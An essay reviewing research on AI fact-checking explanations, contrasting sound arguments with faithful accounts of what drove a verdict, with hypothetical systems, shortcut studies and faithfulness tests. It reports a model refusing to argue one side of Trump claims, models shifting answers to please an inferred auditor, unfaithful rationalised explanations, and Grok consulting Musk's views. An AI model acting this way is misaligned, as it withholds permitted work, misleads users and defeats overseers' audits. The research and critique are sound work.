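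Median accuracy was higher with the prose explanations for both crowdworkers and journalists, but individual results varied more. Schmitt and colleagues report no significance test for accuracy and conclude that explanations did not consistently improve performance. Participants still found the system significantly more useful and easier to understand with explanations, so readers' sense that an explanation has helped them is weak evidence that it has. The published accuracy figures do not separate cases where the system's rating was right from cases where it was wrong, so they cannot show whether journalists were better than crowdworkers at resisting a wrong rating.

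Two other experiments are more encouraging about wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people estimated how likely a language model's guess was to be right, before and after interacting with the model. They moved towards the guess whether it was right or wrong, but less when it was wrong. The model's arguments did not improve their accuracy overall, but when the guess was wrong, people who saw arguments were more accurate than people who did not, the opposite of what Si and colleagues found. This result was exploratory and needs repeating.

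*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how each contributed to a fact-checking system's verdict or certainty. People who read these explanations did not follow the system's wrong advice more often than people who had no explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports more results from what appears to be the same experiment. The 208 participants followed right advice far more often than wrong advice, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to how much they relied on the system. Some said they found errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

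That result is somewhat reassuring about explanations that stay close to the evidence, but it doesn't show that they help. Finding no difference among 208 people doesn't rule out a modest harm. *Show me the evidence* warns that the same style could be highly persuasive if a system cherry-picked its evidence or took it out of context.

Links to the underlying work seem to help readers more. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's statements about data to the steps and results of its analysis. With these citations, people rated correct statements as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate than with no explanation. The paper also cites an experiment on general factual questions by a different Kim and colleagues, where clickable sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, especially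 when the display also marked inconsistencies. Both results fit Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

A live conversation may also help. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could question a fact-checking chatbot that searched the web, and suggests that such chatbots can help correct misinformation. In earlier research, screenshots of ChatGPT's answers did not significantly help people judge headlines. The two experiments also used different models and headlines, so it is unclear whether the web search, the chance to ask questions or something else made the difference.

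The experiments suggest that readers recognise unsoundness best when they can see the fault, either as a contradiction in the text or as a mismatch with evidence in front of them. None of the experiments shows that readers notice missing evidence. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages sometimes lacked a sentence that people needed to judge the claim. In those cases, GPT-3.5's explanations were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% when nothing was missing, and people's own judgements also got worse.

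### Experts and automatic checkers

A defender of the sound-argument view can grant all this and reply that ordinary readers need not judge soundness themselves, just as most people can rely on engineers to judge whether a bridge is safe. Editors or software could test each explanation before publication and reject the unsound ones, which Premise 3 allows.

Expert knowledge helps most if the expert goes back to the sources. After a professional fact-checker instructed them, Danry and colleagues each independently checked whether the headlines and explanations were true, then resolved their disagreements. They used the same procedure for the trivia. Aeroplane black boxes are bright orange, but a sample item in their 2024 paper treats the statement that they are black as true and labels an explanation that says they are bright orange as deceptive. The mistake does not affect the results for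 headlines, but it shows that several careful people can approve a wrong explanation.

But checking the sources takes time, and an editor who reads only the explanation is in much the same position as the participants who caught few of GPT-3.5's mistakes.

Automatic checkers can test every explanation, and they are good at finding some faults. They can confirm that a quoted sentence appears in its source, repeat a calculation, or flag an explanation that contradicts its own verdict. Their broader judgements of quality are less reliable, as Kim and colleagues found with G-Eval, and the checker that Zhu and colleagues used to mark doubtful statements helped only slightly.

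A checker that reads only the evidence the system collected will also miss whatever the system left out. Suppose that 50 of the 150 wrong verdicts in the earlier example of 1,000 result from a one-sided search, and that every sentence in their explanations is true. All 50 pass the check. If the checker works as well as before on the other 100, 14 of those pass too. About 93% of the verdicts that pass are then right, not 97%, and the checker can't raise that share further by reading the same evidence more strictly.

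A checker must run its own search to find what an explanation omits. This makes it a second fact-checking system, and readers gain confidence mainly because two searches led to the same verdict. People who think explanations need only be sound can accept this, because the published explanation would still be a sound argument that someone had tested. But readers who rely on the test without repeating it are trusting the checker, so its error rate matters to them as much as the explanation does.

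A publisher can measure that error rate before relying on the checker. It could take claims with known answers, write explanations that leave out decisive evidence, and count how many the checker approves. For the supplement claim, it would submit the explanation that cites three favourable trials and see whether the checker finds the other nine. The test should also include wrong verdicts the system reached by itself, since planted faults may be easier to find than the system's own.

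## The case for reporting what drove the verdict

Even a perfect check for soundness would approve System B's explanation of the unemployment verdict, and nobody would learn from the check that the system had based the verdict on Reed's name. Supporters of faithfulness have three reasons to object. The publisher may be misinforming readers about its software. Readers can't tell how the system will treat other claims. Someone whose statement the system has wrongly refuted may not know what to challenge.

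### What readers take "because" to mean

Suppose the publisher prints, "Rated false because official figures show a fall of only 35%." The word "because" can introduce evidence for a conclusion or the cause of an event. A rating is something the system did, so readers will naturally take the figures to be its cause. With System B, they will be right about unemployment but mistaken about why the software rated the claim false.

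Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, treat this kind of mismatch as a moral problem. People explain things for several purposes, such as teaching, finding fault and persuading. Someone who asks why a system reached a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right. A developer who trains the system to give convincing explanations puts persuasion first, and the system will then be just as convincing when it is wrong. They compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and an intentional lie, and conclude that pursuing plausibility "is an ethical issue".

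One example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A system wrongly classifies the review as negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It would have classified the review as positive if the film had been about Hawaii. However, its explanation highlights the word "disappointed", which makes the system's bias look like a simple misreading.

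This criticism applies only partly to the sound-argument view, because a system that gave only sound explanations could seldom justify a wrong verdict. But a correct verdict could still hide a prejudice, as it does in System B.

Wang's (2026) position paper, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, helps clarify what the publisher may claim. It discusses language models that predict what people will choose and give reasons for the choice. Wang distinguishes between predicting a decision, generating a sensible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account tracks whatever produced the decision. He thinks researchers should credit a model only with the strongest of these achievements that their evidence supports, which at present is usually one of the first two. Because he is writing about human decisions, his conclusion applies to a system's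 own verdicts only by analogy.

The analogy is useful because Wang asks whether a weaker system could have passed the same test. One of his weaker systems is given the decision and then writes reasons for it, much like the separate components that write explanations in many fact-checking systems. If such a component can write paragraphs as accurate and well sourced as the ones under review, the quality of the reviewed paragraphs shows that the system argues well, but not why it reached its verdicts. A publisher that says the system reached a verdict "because" of the stated reasons is then claiming more than it has tested.

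Wang also considers a version of the parity argument. He cites an experiment in which the experimenters secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. He answers that psychologists treat what people say about their own decisions as data to test, and that we should treat models' explanations with the same caution.

The best objection to the honesty argument is that the publisher can stop claiming to report a cause. It could print "Official figures show a fall of only 35%, so this claim is false" and present this as an argument. Jacovi and Goldberg propose something similar for highlighted text. The model first decides from the whole text. A second component then picks out a passage, and the program accepts it only if the model reaches the same decision from that passage alone. Users can then treat the passage as evidence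 for the decision without assuming the model considered nothing else.

Their design still tests the model, which changing only the wording would not do. But even this test could miss System B's shortcut. In fact-checking, the model normally receives the claim along with the evidence, so if the speaker's name were left in, System B would refute Reed's claim whichever passage it received.

One reply is that the wording does not fully control what readers infer. Jacovi and Goldberg list several conclusions people might reasonably draw from a highlighted passage, from "this supports the decision" to "this is all the information that informed the decision". An argument printed directly beneath a system's verdict could easily suggest the second, even without the word "because".

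Still, the objection mostly succeeds. If a publisher makes no claim about what drove the verdict, and readers do not take it to be making one, it has not misinformed anybody. Honesty requires only that any report it does give be true. Defenders of faithfulness therefore need a reason beyond honesty why people should have this information.

### A hundred claims by one politician

One reason to report what drove the verdict is that people use explanations to predict what a system will do next. Suppose System B checks 100 of Reed's claims and refutes every one because he made it. Ninety are false, so those verdicts are correct, and each can come with a sound explanation that cites good sources such as official figures or council minutes. Someone who reads all 90 explanations would reasonably conclude that System B compares claims with public records. Nothing in them would show that it refutes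 whatever Reed says, so the reader would not expect its wrong verdicts on his ten true claims.

System B is 90% accurate on Reed's claims, but a reader who knows his record learns nothing from its verdicts. That reader would already think his next claim had a 90% chance of being false. System B refutes his true and false claims alike, so its verdict doesn't change that estimate.

Compare System A, which examines the evidence. Suppose it makes mistakes on one claim in ten, and does so equally often whether the claim is true or false:

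| Reed's 100 claims | System B | System A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 90 | 90 |
| Claims refuted | 100 | 82 |
| Share of refuted claims that are false | 90% | 99% |
| Claims supported | 0 | 18 |
| Share of supported claims that are true | – | 50% |

The two systems have the same overall accuracy, but only System A's refutations are informative. If Reed became more careful and half of his next 100 claims were true, System A would still be right about 90 times, but System B would be right only 50 times. Readers would have known to expect this if System B had given them a single faithful explanation, "refuted because Councillor Reed said it".

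Someone who thinks soundness is enough can answer that a wrong verdict on a true claim can seldom have a sound explanation, so a publisher that insisted on soundness and checked each new claim's explanation well would catch the ten errors without knowing what caused them. But the checks are slow and imperfect, and readers tend to follow a wrong explanation. An editor who knew the rule would know to examine every refutation of Reed and look for evidence in his favour.

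### Shortcuts in real systems

Machine-learning researchers call a rule like System B's a shortcut. It relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not make that answer right.

A fact-checking system could base its verdict partly on who made the claim. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes a speaker's party and past accuracy as strongly predictive in LIAR, a well-known fact-checking dataset. *Automated Fact Checking* (2018) reports that a speaker's credit history improves the detection of fake news, but rejects applying one trust score to everything a source says, since even reputable sources publish errors. Newer systems may also receive the speaker's name. The instructions in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tell the model that each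 claim will come with a "statement originator". The name could affect the model's verdicts, though the instructions don't show that it does.

The classic demonstration of a shortcut in fact-checking comes from *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, in which Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a language model on FEVER's claims without showing it any evidence. The model chose the right label out of three 61.7% of the time, whereas always giving the most common label would have scored 33.3%. It could do this because the claims contained telltale words. People had often written false claims by adding a negation to a true sentence, so 83% of the training claims containing "did not" had the label "refuted".

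Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which this shortcut would not work. For each pair of claim and evidence, they wrote a second pair with the facts changed. For example, they matched "Tim Roth is an English actor", with evidence that he is English, to "Tim Roth is an American actor", with evidence that he is American. They also combined each claim with the other pair's evidence, which contradicts it. Each claim therefore appears once as supported and once as refuted, so its wording no longer helps. A leading FEVER system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the original data to 58.7% on the new test. Someone reading its mostly correct verdicts on the original data would have had no reason to expect this drop.

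FEVER's claims were artificial, but the problem also appears with real ones. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a model that saw only the claims did better on two collections of real-world claims than one that also saw an accompanying text. But those texts were not proper evidence, so the comparison is a weaker test of whether the model would have used good evidence.

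Current models have other shortcuts. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels that some systems attach to sources, without changing the text of the evidence or the source names. In their view, the labels should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but the content should decide the verdict. Of the verdicts that a model gave with high confidence before or after the swap, 4% to 23% changed for the Qwen3 models, depending on the model and the test, and 16% to 50% changed for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model.

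One claim was that people did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. A Qwen3 model supported it with 95% confidence. When Facebook's label went from "low" to "high", the model refuted the claim with the same confidence.

Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information", which can be reasonable, since a cautious system might decline to rule when it has only unreliable sources. Switches between "supported" and "refuted", which made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test, are harder to defend. With one model, about three quarters of these switches occurred when the swap lowered all the high labels together, which gives no reason to favour the opposite verdict.

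The training data resembled Reed's record in that every claim with a low-trust source was labeled "refuted". In the main test, training the larger Qwen3 model on these data raised the share of changed verdicts from 10.5% to 15.0%, while its accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.1%. All of the increase came from moves to or from "not enough information", and outright reversals became rarer. These details don't quite fit the idea that the model had learned to refute anything from a low-trust source.

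Su and colleagues also instructed the models to let the content decide. Changes then became more common in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the same instructions advised against giving a verdict when all the evidence came from low-trust sources. A publisher could put such a rule in its instructions, repeat it on its methods page in good faith, and still describe its system wrongly.

A model may also rely on information from its training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. A model that depended on them should then have answered "not enough information". GPT-4o-mini kept about 45% of its original accuracy on FEVER. A Llama model given ordinary training for the task was right 96% of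 the time at first and kept 89% of that accuracy after four rounds of deletions.

Some of these verdicts may have been based on other evidence still in the text, since FEVER's annotators did not mark every relevant sentence. But Deng and colleagues attribute much of the effect to memory. If they are right, a model can cite a sentence that proves its verdict even if it would have given the same verdict without that sentence.

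Knowing what drove a verdict matters once the facts change. Schuster and colleagues give the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until July 2019. Before she won, a system that read her Wikipedia page and one that relied on memory could have published the same sound explanation. Once the page was updated, the system reading it would change its verdict, but the one relying on memory might not.

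Shortcuts may also make the explanation less reliable. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied models trained on arithmetic problems, some of which had a feature that revealed the answer. The models skipped steps of the calculation more often on those problems. The paper compares the feature to a hint that a famous professor favours option C, which can lead a language model to choose C and then rationalise the choice.

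### Grounds for a challenge

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* reports two studies in which a chatbot's mistaken verdict on a true headline lowered people's trust in the headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points on average when the chatbot called the headline false, and rose by 0.93 and 1.09 points when it called the headline true.

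A person has to know why a decision was made in order to contest it. Jacovi and Goldberg, in their earlier opinion paper, imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it has legal consequences.

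To fill in their example, suppose the explanation cites two earlier convictions, but the model relied mostly on the defendant's postcode. The defence lawyer will argue about the convictions and may well lose. Nobody will challenge the use of the postcode, although the judge might have rejected the prediction at once if they had known about it. With no explanation, the lawyer would at least have asked what the prediction was based on.

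Reed has an advantage over the defendant, since he can often prove that his claim is true. Say he claims that the council built 400 homes last year. System B rates this false, and its explanation cites a report of 310 homes that covers only the first nine months. Reed sends in the full-year figure, and the publisher corrects the verdict. A month later, the system rates another of his true claims false, and its explanation misreads a budget. He can win every such dispute without ever challenging the rule that produced the verdicts.

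If Reed knew the rule, he could complain instead that it breaks the fact-checkers' code, which forbids verdicts that depend on the speaker. He could ask the publisher to review all 100 verdicts and stop using his name to decide them. The 90 correct verdicts would stand, but he might still object to them if the system let other councillors' false claims pass.

Knowing what drove a verdict is more useful when the evidence can't settle the claim. Fair-minded people could weigh the same evidence differently for a claim such as "the mayor broke her promise on housing". Reed would then have no decisive document to send in, and his best argument might be that the system did not weigh the evidence at all. He has less need of that argument when an official table can decide the question. If the table shows that his claim is true, the verdict must be withdrawn, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see why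 he should be better off for knowing that the system was prejudiced.

### Two incidents with Grok

In 2025, the answers of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, twice turned out to be shaped by influences its users had not expected. Grok is a general chatbot, not a dedicated fact-checking system, but people can ask it factual questions.

In February, users on X found an instruction in Grok's system prompt, the text that xAI gives the model before any question. The instruction was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation, that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved.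 He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*).

Suppose someone had asked Grok at the time to check the claim that Musk spreads misinformation. Grok could have answered that it found no good evidence, and accurately described every source it used. If the sources it ignored would have changed the verdict, that answer would be unsound as well as unfaithful, so both views would reject it. But Musk's critics could not have learned from the answer why Grok ignored those sources. They might have sent in more articles, which Grok would have been instructed to ignore too. Users learned the reason because they could read Grok's instructions, and Babuschkin cited this as evidence that the system was working as it should.

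The second incident followed the release of Grok 4 in July. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press story, describes a test by Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, who asked about the conflict in the Middle East without mentioning Musk. Grok 4 displays some of the steps it takes before answering, and these included searching X for Musk's opinions. "Currently looking at his views to see if they guide the answer," it wrote.

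One outside expert thought the behaviour was built into the model, while another suggested that Grok took questions about its opinion as questions about the views of xAI's leaders. xAI did not reply to the Associated Press, but published a statement on 15 July, which Willison (2025) quotes. According to xAI, when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the system prompt and released the details.

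Willison asked for an opinion, so no official source could have settled the question, and the search alone doesn't prove that Musk's views determined the answer. But a user who saw only a well-argued final answer would not have known to ask whether they did. In both incidents people needed information about the process, which they got from the published instructions and the displayed steps. This supports disclosing what influences a system, but it doesn't show that each explanation must include that disclosure.

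### Testing the system over many claims

The prediction and contestability arguments face the same objection, that testing exposes shortcuts and bias better than explanations do. A publisher can find System B's rule just by resubmitting Reed's 100 claims under another councillor's name. The test doesn't rely on anything the system writes about itself, and it shows how often the name changes the verdict, which a single explanation can't show.

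Past research supports this objection. Schuster and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues all found their shortcuts by changing the input and comparing the verdicts, not by reading explanations. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to named sources. It had models rate their agreement with the same statements, either with the source hidden or with the statements attributed to people from different countries or to other models, and found that the attribution changed the ratings.

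A publisher that had to choose between well-designed tests and an unverified explanation for every verdict should choose the tests. Whether the tests make faithful explanations unnecessary depends on what they miss.

A test may use the wrong claims. If System B refutes any claim that has contrary evidence against it or Reed's name on it, changing the name on his 90 false claims has no effect, and only his ten true claims can reveal the rule. An auditor who picks ten of Reed's claims at random has about a 33% chance of picking no true ones, and would then report that the speaker's name made no difference.

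An audit may also fail to vary the feature that matters. An auditor who changes only names will not notice an effect of reliability labels, or of where the evidence appears in the prompt, which *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* identifies as another influence on accuracy. Effects that depend on a combination of features are even harder to find. If System B distrusted Reed only on unemployment, a test that used his claims about housing would find nothing, and 20 features form 190 possible pairs.

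Software can help with the search, but it has trouble with combinations too. *UNMASK* (2026), a tool for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, compares how well language models detect whether a text has a given feature. For simple features, three models agreed with an exact check 97% to 99.5% of the time. For features that combined several conditions or involved a negation, agreement fell to between 58.2% and 84.8%. Partly for this reason, the tool uses ordinary program code to detect features.

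Models can also behave differently when tested. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models changed their answers to political questions depending on who seemed to be asking. All six moved further to the right for an apparent conservative Republican than to the left for an apparent progressive Democrat. If the direction were random, all six would agree only about 3% of the time. The result of such an audit depends partly on who the auditor appears to be. It also depends on how the questions are worded. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), which analysed 5,280 responses from six models, found more partisan bias with neutral questions than with ones designed to provoke it. An audit that used only the provocative questions would have underestimated the bias.

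Other differences don't change the verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), a Llama model refused to write a passage supporting claims about Trump, but the final verdicts stayed stable, even when the system retrieved quite different documents. Strictly speaking, the refusal did not drive the verdicts, so it would appear in a record of the process but not in an audit that compared only verdicts. It still matters because a system that can't write the case for one side treats the two sides unequally, which might affect the verdict on a closer question.

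Test results can also go out of date. A test of Grok in January 2025 could not have found an instruction that an employee added in February. By May, Grok's behaviour had changed again, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cited the February incident as evidence that Grok's opinions were "subject to change". A publisher would have to repeat its tests whenever the model, the instructions or the search tool changed, and it may not always know when a supplier has changed one of them.

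A publisher can reduce most of these gaps by testing true claims from unpopular speakers, varying several features together, making its tests look like ordinary use and rerunning them after every update. But an audit usually produces a rate, which doesn't show whether a particular verdict was affected. If 15% of a system's confident verdicts depend on reliability labels, Reed still doesn't know whether the verdict on his housing claim is one of them.

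The publisher could find out what drove the verdict by running the test on that claim alone, with Reed's name removed, then with the labels swapped, then with both changes together. It could then tell him, "The system no longer refutes this claim when we remove your name." This explanation is partly faithful because it truly describes something that drove the verdict, even though it came from a test rather than from the model. Reed could use it to demand a review of his other 99 verdicts, and readers could use it to decide how much weight to give the next verdict.

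## Whether faithful explanations can be produced and recognised

The message "The system no longer refutes this claim when we remove your name" is only as reliable as the test behind it. Publishers with a duty to explain verdicts faithfully would need a way to find out what drove each verdict, and outsiders would need a way to check the publishers' reports. Neither can see the decision process directly. Even if a publisher printed every number that a language model computed while refuting Reed's claim, nobody could tell from reading them whether his name mattered. Researchers therefore measure a proxy that they expect to rise and fall with faithfulness.

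### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, without separate information about how that process went. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision being explained. Because models flatter users, invent facts and repeat biases, they can give a coherent reason for an answer that had some other cause.

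Because a model lacks access to its own processing, its account of itself does not come from introspection, but the account could still be right. A model trained on many descriptions of how people check statistics may correctly guess that it compared two figures, as Siegel and colleagues suggested. Asking for an explanation can also change a model's decision, but this matters less for a system that always explains itself, because readers see the decision made with that request.

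Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured how often models name the right reason for their choices. They had four fairly small models, each with and without extended reasoning, choose between two imaginary drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight the model gave each attribute. The formula predicted the models' choices on 100 new problems 80% of the time, but the attribute a model named as most important had the most influence in the formula only 61% of the time.

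Some of these mismatches may be due to errors in the formula, because when it predicted the wrong option, it also credited an attribute that favoured that option. But only one to three attributes favoured either option in any problem, so a model could often have named the right one by guessing among them. When one attribute was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models named it in fewer than 1% of cases.

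Given their doubts, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, and leaving high-stakes decisions to people. This resembles the sound-argument view, but they also hold that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". These positions are compatible if they apply to different uses. A doctor weighing the evidence for and against a diagnosis needs good arguments, but someone acting on the system's own verdict also needs to know what that verdict depended on.

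### Why the tests are hard to trust

Most tests of faithfulness change the input or the explanation and check how this affects the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind such tests, and Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of them holds for language models.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption is hard to apply when a single model can give different answers and explanations for the same prompt. Suppose a system refutes a claim in nine runs out of ten, regardless of who made it. If a publisher runs it once with Reed's name and once without, the verdicts will differ 18% of the time, although the name has no effect. In about half of those cases, the publisher would wrongly tell Reed that his name had been decisive. Running each version many times would expose the mistake, but it would cost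 more.

Tests also assume that a model treats similar inputs similarly unless its reasoning has changed. But removing even a comma can change a model's answer, so if removing Reed's name changes the verdict, the cause might be the edit itself rather than the name. A publisher can partly control for this by trying several other names and some edits that should make no difference.

The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. But a model may ignore the input and answer from memory, or refuse to answer because the edited text looks unnatural. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that the first of these results is informative. If an explanation attributes the verdict to a passage, but removing the passage doesn't change the verdict, the explanation is probably unfaithful, unless either of two influences would have been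 enough on its own.

Different tests can also disagree about the same model. In one chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun trained models to improve on one test of faithfulness and checked whether their scores on others rose too. Some tests altered the model's written reasoning. Others made the model unlearn the knowledge in a reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. Gains on one test of written reasoning did not consistently carry over to the others, and gains carried over between the two kinds of test more strongly in one direction than in the other.

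Sun concludes that the tests capture different facets of faithfulness and that researchers should use several together. The results could also mean that some of the tests barely measure faithfulness. Sun's thesis cites a finding that making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the unlearning score substantially. In another chapter, Sun reports that highlighted words could score well on faithfulness and still be a poor guide to whether a model had used the text supplied to it, which is what a fact-checker would want to know.

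### Pairs of explanations with a known answer

To find out which tests of faithfulness work, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava created some for *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing the facts stored in a model. They gave one copy of the model the false claim that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the claim that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is therefore faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

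A test of faithfulness receives both explanations along with the first copy, and it passes if it scores the faithful one higher. Its overall score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, with ties counting as half, so random guessing scores 0.5. Besides simple fact-checking questions, Zaman and Srivastava used analogies, counting problems and questions that need several steps. The fact-checking results for two models were:

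| Test | What it does | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | Replaces the explanation with dots | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Early Answering | Cuts the explanation short | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that influenced the answer and the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the explanation | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Adding Mistakes | Inserts errors into the explanation | 0.53 | 0.43 |
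| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Two of the six tests worked fairly well, and the others were close to guessing. Filler Tokens was the only test to beat chance significantly on every task with both models, but it scored only 0.68 and 0.59 on questions that need several steps. It also worked only when it measured how far the model's confidence fell. When it recorded only whether the answer changed, its fact-checking score with Qwen dropped from 0.83 to 0.50.

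The good results come from favourable conditions. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models by putting the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. When they altered a model's weights instead, the fact-checking edits were much less successful. The high scores may therefore apply to verdicts that depend on text in the prompt, such as retrieved evidence, but not to verdicts that depend on the model's memory. An auditor also normally has only one explanation to judge, and a test that ranks pairs well does not establish what score a single explanation needs to be acceptable.

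The method can't assess tests that change the input and ask for a new explanation, such as the one used by Matton and colleagues. It also doesn't show whether any test could distinguish System B's paragraph of official figures from an admission that the speaker's name decided the verdict, because the two explanations in each of the method's pairs give the same kind of reason.

An auditor doesn't always need a general measure of faithfulness. Anyone with access to the system can test a specific causal claim, such as "removing your name changes the verdict", by running the system repeatedly with and without the name. Confirming that the explanation omits no other influence is much harder, because an audit can miss any feature it doesn't vary.

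Publishers can use the same tests to produce explanations. One method in Sun's thesis finds pairs of passages whose agreement or conflict appears to have influenced a fact-checking model, then steers the model to refer to them when it explains its uncertainty. The resulting explanations scored better on a test that changes the input. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want language models to put the output of technical methods into plain words, but they warn that a model may omit or invent causes, so they recommend checking the text afterwards.

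### Letting the argument compute the verdict

Another way to get a faithful explanation is to build a system whose explanation produces the verdict. Rule-based and proof-based checkers work this way. To check a claim that unemployment halved, a program could divide the new rate, 5.2, by the old rate, 8.0, and refute the claim because the result, 0.65, is above 0.5. The calculation is both the argument and the cause of the verdict. But something still has to find the right rates and translate "halved" into a rule, and if a language model does that, its choices need explaining too. Such checkers also work for only a narrow range of claims, as Guo and colleagues noted.

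Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, apply the idea to ordinary language. Take the claim that the mayor broke her promise on housing, which no single document can settle. Their system handles it in three steps:

1. A language model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. The first might be "She promised 1,000 homes in her first term, and the city has finished 700." The second might be "Her term has another year to run." The model may decline if it has no convincing argument for one side.
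2. In separate prompts, the model gives its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case. Suppose that it gives the supporting argument 0.6 and the attacking one 0.8.
3. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD combines these scores with a starting score for the claim. The system rates the claim true if the result is above 0.5 and false otherwise.

The formula first combines the arguments on each side. If the supporting arguments have strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, their combined strength is

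*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

The combined strength of the attacking arguments, *A*, works in the same way. With one argument on a side, the result is simply that argument's strength. If the claim's starting score is *v*₀, its final score is

- *v*₀ + (1 − *v*₀)(*S* − *A*) when the support is stronger,
- *v*₀ − *v*₀(*A* − *S*) when the attack is stronger,
- *v*₀ when they are equal.

With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim about the mayor ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 0.4, so the system rates it false. If a reader points out that no building site in the city will finish within the year, and an editor lowers the attacking argument's score from 0.8 to 0.5, the claim's score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 0.55, and the verdict changes to true. In a deeper version, the two arguments have their own supporting and attacking arguments, and the system applies the formula from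 the bottom of the tree upwards.

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rated a claim false, and lowering the score of a fallacious argument against it from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict. They prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim can never lower the claim's final score, and that raising the score of an argument against the claim can never raise it. Telling a chatbot that it is wrong carries no such guarantee. But the proof covers only the direction of the change, so an editor who lowered the score of a good argument would move the verdict in the wrong direction just as reliably.

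In this design, the demands for a faithful explanation and a sound argument partly coincide, because readers see the same arguments that produced the verdict. Nobody can insert a verdict first and have the model defend it, as Devasier did with LLaDA. But if the model already leans towards one answer, its scores can reflect that.

The design does not ensure that the arguments are sound. They come from the model's memory, with no sources for a reader to open, and the formula cannot test whether they are true. It can also count one point several times. If the model supported the claim with three arguments at 0.5 each, their combined strength would be 0.875, enough to outweigh an attack at 0.8 even if all three made the same point in different words. Freedman and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by allowing only one argument on each side of a statement.

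### The cost in accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, and an eighth model on the medical set alone. Averaged over the 22 combinations of model and claim set, their results are:

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true or false | 67% |
| Ask the model to reason step by step first | 69% |
| Ask only for the model's confidence in the claim | 66% |
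| Arguments, with a neutral starting score | 61–62% |
| Arguments, starting from the model's confidence in the claim | 66–67% |

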